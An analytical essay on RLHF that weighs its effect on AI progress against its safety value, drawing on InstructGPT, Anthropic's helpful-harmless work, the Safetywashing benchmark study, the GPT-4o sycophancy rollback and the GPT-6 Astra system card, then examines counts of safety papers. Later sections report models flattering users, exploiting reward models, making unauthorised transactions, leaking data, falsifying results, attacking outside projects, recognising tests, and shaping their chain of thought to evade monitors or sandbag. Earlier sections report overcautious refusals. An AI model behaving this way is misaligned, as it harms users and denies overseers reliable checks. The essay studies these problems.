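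A 130-fold gain across everything a model can do would equal about three and a half years of growth in training compute, if developers increased compute fourfold each year. But Davidson and colleagues warn that the figure is too optimistic, because the judges rated the models on what RLHF had trained them to do. The tuned models showed little or no gain on many standard language benchmarks. The gain exceeded 130-fold on three, one testing truthfulness and two testing summarisation.

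The measure can also be huge when more pretraining helps little. Suppose judges' ratings of an untuned model rise by 1 point for every tenfold increase in compute. A method that adds 3.6 points then has a gain of 10 to the power 3.6, or about 4,000. If ratings rose by 3 points for every tenfold increase, the same 3.6 points would give a gain of only about 16. An untuned model of any size mostly continues text, so its ability to follow instructions probably improves slowly with size. The 3,900 figure is best read as evidence that following instructions takes little compute to teach and a lot to get by pretraining alone.

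Other post-training methods also produced large gains without learning from preferences. Showing a model a few solved examples in its prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests. Asking it to reason step by step gave about 9 on some mathematics and common-sense questions, though Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains on more recent models. In 2021, researchers trained a second model to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, then used it to pick the best of 100 attempts. This let a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, a gain of more than 26. Training on whether answers are right is closer to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than to RLHF.

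Checkable tasks have since become a much larger part of training. By Lambert's figures for DeepSeek's R1, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much processor time as pretraining the underlying model. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues put the reward model and reinforcement learning together at about 0.2%. These are different kinds of estimate, but the gap is large. Estimates of RLHF's effect on progress should leave out R1's gains from training on checkable tasks.

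Early RLHF research may still have sped up AI development indirectly. Christiano recalls that the OpenAI team that fine-tuned language models on human preferences had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with large models while others were developing GPT-2. Experience with reinforcement learning on language models could also have made the later methods easier to develop. Habryka's estimate was about investment, so it did not count these effects. They are probably limited, since reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF and a correct answer is an obvious thing to reward.

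### Whether other companies would have developed it

Christiano was confident that others would have developed RLHF, partly because he had talked to people at OpenAI before he started on it. He never found it remotely plausible that nobody would think of applying reinforcement learning to language models. If companies didn't adopt it, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. He also thought developers might later need so few human ratings that they could rely on a model's own predictions of what people would say.

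Habryka remembered Christiano making a different argument before ChatGPT, though he said he might have the details wrong. In his recollection, Christiano thought RLHF was unlikely to be a major commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. If that was the argument, ChatGPT weakened it. A method can be valuable for years before most companies notice, which also makes it harder to be confident that rivals would have developed RLHF quickly.

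Many companies now use RLHF or related methods, including some, like DeepSeek, with no obvious connection to its pioneers. This does little to settle the question, because they adopted it after OpenAI had published the method and ChatGPT had shown its commercial potential. Evidence from before November 2022 would be more useful, but it is thin. The only other case Habryka could think of was Anthropic, which was hardly independent of OpenAI.

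It is too strong to assume that all of the investment ChatGPT attracted would have come without it, or that none would have. Christiano suggested asking how much investment was moved forward in time, and by how long. He thought the public would have found out how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have done the same from its release, then ChatGPT added about $3 billion in total.

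That calculation reduces the estimated effect of releasing ChatGPT in November much more than that of RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too. For RLHF, the relevant delay is how much longer a company would have taken to produce a similarly usable chatbot without the work of 2017 to 2020. OpenAI was already selling models made with supervised tuning on rated answers in 2022, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of many years. But the people who built those models had learned from the earlier RLHF work, so the delay may have been longer.

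### Whether a delay would have lasted

Christiano also argued that slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF would have done less good than it seems, because progress would have been faster later. Pretrained models already had abilities that ordinary users could not easily get at, and researchers call this build-up of unused potential an overhang. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated these abilities for longer, then suddenly realized their mistake, and investment would have jumped.

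He made a similar point about the cost of training. He would much rather the first AI able to transform society took a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one. If companies could raise at most $100 billion for a run, they could scale up tenfold from $10 billion but a hundredfold from $1 billion. The larger increase leaves more room for systems to become much more powerful before anyone has studied the ones in between.

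Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because only those will show realistic versions of the problems. On that view, an extra week in 2018 was worth little, since few people were using that time to reduce the risk. He thought these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. If "most" means three quarters, then even losing 12 weeks because of ChatGPT would do only as much harm as permanently losing 3.

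A commenter replied that it would be better still if people decided not to rush forward when the time came. The commenter also doubted that more advanced AI would make alignment work easier on balance, since reckless people could use it too. The overhang argument is also weaker for computing power than for hidden abilities. People can change their minds about AI in a week, but companies need years to build chip factories and data centres, so investment that arrives late cannot fully catch up.

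Some of the harm that worried Habryka is separate from how many weeks RLHF sped up AI development. He thought ChatGPT had drawn in more companies and that a race between Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder. He also trusted the two companies less than the existing AI laboratories to be careful. Another commenter thought the race might instead help regulation, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, and sudden breakthroughs alarm the public. If Habryka is right, an overhang calculation leaves out much of the damage, because a slower start with fewer competitors would be worth having even if progress later caught up.

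### Whether acceleration settles the label

If Habryka is right that RLHF research brought powerful AI six weeks closer, the result of the balance test also depends on what the research did for safety over the same period. A method that sped up AI by six weeks but made reliable oversight possible a year sooner would be good on balance, while one that sped it up by a day and did nothing for safety would be slightly bad. The result doesn't change what problem the researchers were working on.

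The default test uses some of the same evidence, but it creates a problem for both sides. The more certain it is that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the less blame Christiano and his colleagues deserve for speeding up AI, and the less credit they deserve for the benefits. Habryka has the opposite problem. If the lack of RLHF was holding AI back and nobody else was about to develop it, its pioneers bear more responsibility for the race, but their early work was also neglected research on how to get AI systems to do what people want.

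## Does preference training make models safer?

The balance test weighs how much RLHF sped up AI against whether preference training makes models safer. Two studies from the spring of 2022 did the most to shape the claim that preference training improves safety, and in each, a company tested its own models.

### What changed in InstructGPT

OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, to those from a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the people who trained it.

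A preference like this is weak evidence about safety, since a contractor may like an answer simply because it is clearer. The researchers therefore measured several kinds of bad behaviour separately. They had first asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how a customer would use the text.

One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions. In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results section, they describe the gains as small but significant, based on human ratings, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They also thank two researchers for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains. The more modest description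 is probably more accurate.

The evidence on invented facts is stronger. In tasks such as summarising a document, where an answer should contain only information from the original text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results on toxic language depended on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. Training had made the model better at following instructions, including requests for toxic text.

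InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a character, and measured how the model divided its probability between the two. An unbiased model would split it evenly, which gives an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 bit. A model that puts 90% on one sentence has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT split its probability less evenly. The pattern was hard to interpret, because the model became more certain of its choices whether or not they matched a stereotype.

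Ouyang and colleagues think the models' greatest limitation may be that they usually followed an instruction even when the result could cause harm. They also warn that a model that follows intentions better is easier to misuse, for instance to write convincing misinformation. The models had smaller faults too. One was hedging, which the researchers suspect the model learned because contractors were told to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It also accepted a false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories.

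### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests. A month later, Anthropic's researchers tried training models to do so. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they collected two separate sets of human judgements. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with an ordinary task and picked the better response. In others they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response so that the researchers could train the model to avoid such responses.

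A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other. In the bank robbery example, a detailed plan is both the most helpful reply and the most harmful, so a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness will tend to prefer it. Reward models trained on both sets could do well on both. The language models that Bai and colleagues then trained were very helpful, and people found them much harder to provoke than models trained only to be helpful.

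Earlier versions of the model were so cautious that they gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to their training data. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a very good score on provocative prompts, and because crowdworkers had marked only the worse response, the model learned what to avoid but never saw a skilful reply. The researchers wanted it to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

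The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank as models grew. When the researchers made harmlessness judgements count ten times as heavily in training a reward model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. People who judged only helpfulness still preferred models trained only for helpfulness, though, and the researchers think that caution may slightly reduce performance.

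The other results were more mixed. The training improved scores on TruthfulQA, but Bai and colleagues doubt that human feedback is the best way to make models honest. The trained models wrote more warmly about people of every race and religion in the test, but that does not mean they treated the groups more equally. Their gender biases stayed very close to those of the underlying models.

The researchers also checked how much of the improvement came from the language model learning to exploit a reward model's mistakes. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the reward model used in training giving higher scores, which shows that longer training was partly teaching the language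 model to exploit that reward model's mistakes.

### The alignment tax

Both teams also measured the alignment tax, the lost performance or extra cost of making a model aligned. A large tax would give companies a reason to sell unaligned models.

InstructGPT paid one. Its scores fell below GPT-3's on reading comprehension, on choosing a sensible ending for a passage and on translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by letting the model go on practising next-token prediction on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. This adds a term to the RLHF objective:

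$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here z is a piece of pretraining text, and γ sets how much weight training gives to predicting it. Adding this text to training reduced the drop in performance on every dataset, and the model beat GPT-3 on a test of choosing endings. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation, but contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

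Raising β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, worked less well than mixing pretraining text into the training. It greatly reduced reward and never fully restored the reading scores. But mixing in pretraining text may reinforce bad behaviour that developers are trying to train out, since the text can contain examples of it.

Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax depends on model size. Below about 10 billion parameters, their models did worse on standard benchmarks after RLHF. At 13 and 52 billion, they did better than before without worked examples and about as well with them. Models that had first received extra training on computer code became better at programming after RLHF, although none of the feedback concerned code. The researchers call these gains an alignment bonus, and they warn that experiments on small models alone would have given the wrong impression.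 The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better than the small ones.

A capability bonus is good news for anyone who wants companies to adopt safety methods, but it also strengthens the critics' commercial argument. Bai and colleagues write that "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". But the bonus came from training for helpfulness and harmlessness together. When the researchers looked at the two aims separately, harmlessness, which is closer to what most people mean by safety, was the one that involved a trade-off.

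### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks merely reflect general ability, which is the worry behind the balance test. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had proposed that test, also worked on the paper.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. The result is one number for each model:

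$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight. The squared weights sum to 1. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. This combined score captures about 71% of the variation among the chat models. In Ren and colleagues' examples, a Chinese model with half a billion parameters scores −7.56, and Meta's Llama-3 70B scores 4.58.

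The last step ranks the models by this number and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compares the two rankings. The measure is Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models have the same order in both rankings, except that the top two change places. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A value near 100% means that the abler model nearly always does better on the safety benchmark too. A negative value means that abler models tend to do worse.

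For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
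| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions; used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
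| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure what preference training most directly aims to improve, and more capable models score higher on both. On MT-Bench, some of the best models without chat tuning beat many models that had it. A company could therefore raise these scores by pretraining a larger model and present the result as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Google DeepMind reported scores from one part of the bias test BBQ as a safety measure. That part checks reading comprehension by asking questions whose answers are clear from the text, and its scores closely track general ability.

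A property can correlate with ability and still matter for safety, since a more competent system is less likely to cause an accident. The models in the sample also differ enormously in size, so the correlations mostly reflect differences between tiny and huge models. They do not measure what preference training does to a particular model. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

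The most worrying result from Ren and colleagues is that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, gets worse as models become more capable, so companies cannot count on scaling alone to reduce it. Preference training may contribute, because people like agreement, but it cannot be the only cause. They found almost the same correlation, −65.6%, among models with no chat tuning.

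### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that showed how preference training can make a model more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, tried to limit the damage on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

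OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

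For example, suppose a balanced answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 20%, the balanced answer wins by 0.84 to 0.50, but at 50% the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. Training can therefore reward flattery even if nobody tells the model to flatter anyone and each signal is useful on its own.

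The tests before release missed the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who liked it. The model also did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

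Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour plainly contradicted the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

The episode suggests that the effects of preference training depend on whose preferences count and over what period. It doesn't show that such training always produces flatterers, since the version OpenAI restored had also gone through reinforcement learning on reward signals, and the company described its responses as more balanced. A thumbs-up records what someone thought of an answer at that moment, but the harm from a flattering answer about a medical worry or a grievance may come weeks later. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model over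 bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

### From conversations to agent tasks

Safety training on chats can also leave harmful behavior in place in other settings. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model trained this way behaved well in chat-style conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools.

Other experiments have found that good behaviour can carry over to new situations. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues showed that a model can become more helpful on unfamiliar tasks, but they did not test whether it would also show restraint in those tasks. Restraint matters a great deal to a company that sells agents able to send emails and spend money.

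Some of the most recent figures on this come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked in realistic office applications, such as email and sales software. The tasks were deliberately risky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

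| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

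Without the policy, misaligned outcomes were 82% less common with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, which is closer to what customers experience, they were about 63% less common. The policy alone more than halved Sol's rate, so a developer can get some of the benefit from a page of instructions, without further training.

Preference training may have contributed to Astra's gains, but OpenAI does not say so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes at every stage, from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. The system card adds that OpenAI taught the model to apply the Model Spec through many varied examples, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in training on other tasks. OpenAI gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

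Other tests point mostly the same way. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and had a monitoring system flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra was more likely to be flagged for searching for passwords and other credentials. Its reasoning also included the possibility that it was being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning included this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

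The outside evaluators in the system card were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

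The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. After the institute revised the rules to prohibit internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

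### Separating safety from usefulness

The balance test measures a method's extra safety, ΔS − kΔG, which is its gain in safety minus the gain that its effect on general ability would normally bring. Training models to refuse harmful requests passes this test most easily. Anthropic's harmlessness training made models safer against misuse and slightly less useful, so general improvement cannot explain the gain. But developers may not need preference training to block such requests, because Bai and colleagues could also reject most of them with a detector for unusual inputs, using few or no harmful examples.

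InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness is harder to classify. The model did no better than GPT-3 on most standard benchmarks, so if those define general ability, ΔG is zero or negative and the whole gain counts as safety. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist treats following clear instructions as a general capability, and InstructGPT improved on that more than on anything else. By their accounting, the drop in toxic language hardly counts as extra safety, since it appeared only when the model was instructed to be respectful. Anthropic's larger models are even harder to classify, because their truthfulness and benchmark scores improved together.

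Safety on Astra's office test looks more separable from capability. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement that Astra scored 72.6% on a benchmark of computer use, compared with 65.7% for Sol. That rise is modest next to the fall in misaligned outcomes, though the two scales aren't comparable and nobody has estimated k for this test. The three GPT-5.6 models offer a rough check. Without the policy, Sol had misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time, Terra 13.5% and Luna 19.7%. On a test of medical answers for clinicians, they scored 60.5, 57.7 and 55.7 respectively, so the most capable of the three was not the safest. Three models are too few to give a reliable correlation, but they give no sign that more capable models automatically behave better in office tasks.

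Safety gains can therefore be separated from gains in usefulness in some cases, most clearly when the safe action is to refuse or to stop and ask. They are hardest to separate when being safer means giving a better answer, and much of the early evidence for RLHF came from such cases.

### Work that people cannot judge

All the 2022 results depend on people recognising the better answer. Bai and colleagues print an exchange in which the model's reply about the origin of the word "gaol" contains mistakes that most readers would not catch without a reference book. They conclude that once errors become that subtle, human feedback will no longer penalise them properly. In the same study, crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. That figure is impressive for a commercial assistant but weaker as evidence of accuracy, since the crowdworkers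 may have missed similar errors.

Ouyang and colleagues similarly admit that their work on InstructGPT, which improved the models of the day, did not directly address problems that arise only with systems beyond human ability. They point to earlier OpenAI work on summarising whole books, which used RLHF on a task whose results people find hard to check.

Scalable oversight is meant for such tasks, but two benchmarks used to study it, GPQA and QuALITY, are among the benchmarks whose scores track general ability most closely. Ren and colleagues conclude that much work on oversight amounts to getting better answers to hard questions. This criticism applies less to experiments like Kenton and colleagues' debate training, which used one model and changed only how a judge supervised it.

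Astra's results concern harms that are fairly easy to check afterwards, such as a payment that went through without approval. It is much harder to tell whether a model deliberately underperformed on a task such as a safety evaluation or alignment research, because its actions could look exactly like an honest failure. OpenAI says that a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts, can help in these cases.

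OpenAI found that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which sometimes let it escape detection. When researchers instructed it to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without their specialised monitors detecting this. OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It is fairly confident that training did not directly grade the reasoning, but Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning.

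These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade its monitors, so they do not show that it does this unprompted. But they do mean that a model's visible behaviour can improve while outsiders, and even its developer, become less able to check behaviour that is hard to see. If later models follow this trend, OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

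## How the label changes counts of safety papers

Most of the figures on Astra come from OpenAI, which ran the tests and chose what to release. Outsiders often compare companies' commitment to safety by looking at their published papers, which anyone can check. In *IAPS*, a short LessWrong post, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that the best available way to value a company's safety publications was to count the papers and perhaps ask friends for their impressions.

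Anyone counting safety papers has to decide whose papers to collect, what qualifies as safety research, and who will read and classify each paper. RLHF makes safety research hard to define, and researchers have handled this in different ways.

### How three studies collected and sorted papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers read through the companies' websites and used a program to search a large preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They included a paper if it could help developers build systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 80 included papers and assigned each to the category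 that fitted best, using a language model as a check.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also included Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, and covered January 2020 to March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI and kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "alignment" or "testing". They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about safety and reliability, and to sort the remaining 1,178 into eight categories.

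The largest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subdomains.

| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* |
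|---|---|---|---|
| Whose papers | Three AI companies | Five companies, six universities | Anyone accepted at three conferences |
| Period | 2022 to mid-2024 | 2020 to early 2025 | 2019 to 2026 |
| All papers | Not counted | 9,439 | 55,794 |
| Safety papers | 80 | 1,178 | 2,328 |
| Category closest to RLHF | Enhancing human feedback | Alignment | Alignment training |
| Who classified | The researchers, with a language model as a check | A language model | A language model |

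Delaney and colleagues collected only safety papers, so their percentages describe how companies divide their safety research, not what share of all the companies' research goes to safety. The other two studies can measure that share.

### What each study groups with RLHF

Delaney and colleagues define their human-feedback category as better ways of using human preferences in training when people might struggle to judge a model's outputs. They treat RLHF itself as a key technique, although the definition sounds like scalable oversight. The category also includes AI feedback, such as Constitutional AI, debate, and iterated amplification. It therefore combines a method that companies use in nearly every product with others that they consider too early in development to help with current systems.

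Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post that the category was very wide and took in "basically any post-training paper" that mentioned aligning something. He also complained that papers were missing or mislabelled. Oscar Delaney replied that Conmy had been looking at a language model's provisional labels, which the researchers had since corrected. Delaney conceded that the best category can be unclear for a paper that touches on several areas, but he did not respond to the objection that this one was too wide.

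Delaney and colleagues put one of the corrected papers under enhancing human feedback. It reports the experiment with the small checking model, in which training made the solver less accurate but its work easier for people to judge. Someone who drops the entire category because they regard RLHF as capabilities work would also drop this paper.

Strauss and colleagues use an even wider definition. They describe alignment as covering post-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and they tell the classifier that alignment includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless". Under that wording, a paper on making a chatbot follow customers' instructions more reliably is a safety paper. The category also includes research on deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, so removing it entirely would discard some of the work that people worried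 about catastrophe care about most.

The conference study has separate subdomains for alignment training and scalable oversight, which allows a cleaner recalculation. Its summary does not explain whether a paper on making chatbots more helpful belongs in alignment training or in general capabilities. The study includes the classifier's instructions and its reasoning for each paper, so readers can look up individual cases, and it acknowledges that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy. If the classifier put most helpfulness papers in general capabilities, the alignment-training total already excludes the work that critics of RLHF object to most, but if it put them in alignment training, the total includes a good deal of product research.

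Other definitions would give different answers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions effectively with minimal side effects in real use. InstructGPT would easily qualify. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier count by a Georgetown University research centre, covers reward learning, robustness and interpretability. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt* (2025), by a researcher at an academic AI safety centre, puts RLHF and Constitutional AI under teaching models human-aligned objectives and lists scalable oversight separately.

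A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts is also sensitive to the writer's choice of words. OpenAI titled the InstructGPT paper "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback". An earlier version on its website had the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions". A reader who saw only the titles could reasonably label the paper as capabilities research and the earlier version as safety research.

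### The counts without RLHF

Removing a category changes the total and also the share of every category that remains. Suppose a study has N safety papers, of which h are in the category that includes RLHF. Another category with c papers then goes from

$$\frac{c}{N} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{c}{N-h}$$

of the total. In the study by Delaney and colleagues, N is 80 and h is 31, which leaves 49 papers.

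| Category | Papers | Share of 80 | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Removed |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% | 39% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | 20% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | 4% |
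| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without the human feedback category, interpretability makes up 39% of the papers, the same share that human feedback had before. The three companies' main interest then seems to be understanding the insides of models rather than learning from human judgements, although Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of 17 to Anthropic. The 17 does not match the 19 in their results and may be left over from an earlier draft, but 12 is a majority of either total.

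Someone who accepts debate as safety research but not ordinary RLHF would remove only some of the 31 papers. Suppose 20 of them were about RLHF and AI feedback, and 11 were about debate and other methods for tasks that people can't judge. Removing only the 20 would leave 60 papers, 32% of them on interpretability and 18% on oversight. Interpretability would still be the largest category, but oversight would come second.

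The same subtraction has less effect on the conference figures. Safety papers make up 2,328 of 55,794, or 4.2%. Without the 457 alignment-training papers, 1,871 remain, or about 3.4%. Also removing the 164 papers on scalable oversight, which roughly matches the scope of Delaney and colleagues' category, lowers the share to 3.1%. Interpretability rises from 28% of the safety papers to 35% after the first subtraction and 38% after the second.

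Safety research grew as a share of papers at these conferences even if alignment training is not counted. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in the part of 2026 for which results were available. From 2019 to 2023, 215 of 22,661 accepted papers were on safety, or about 0.9%. From 2024 onwards, 2,113 of 33,133 were, or 6.4%. If all 457 alignment-training papers dated from 2024 or later, removing them would leave 1,656, or 5.0%, which is still about five times the earlier share. If any of them were earlier, the increase would be larger.

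### Company results under the widest definition

Strauss and colleagues' results need some care with the denominator. They list 383 safety papers from companies beside 2,157 under "All Generative AI", which suggests a safety share of about 18%. But their total of 9,439 papers is right only if the second figure leaves out the safety papers:

$$795 + 383 + 6{,}104 + 2{,}157 = 9{,}439$$

The universities have 795 safety papers and 6,104 others, so their safety share is 11.5%. The companies' share is about 15%, or 383 of 2,540 papers.

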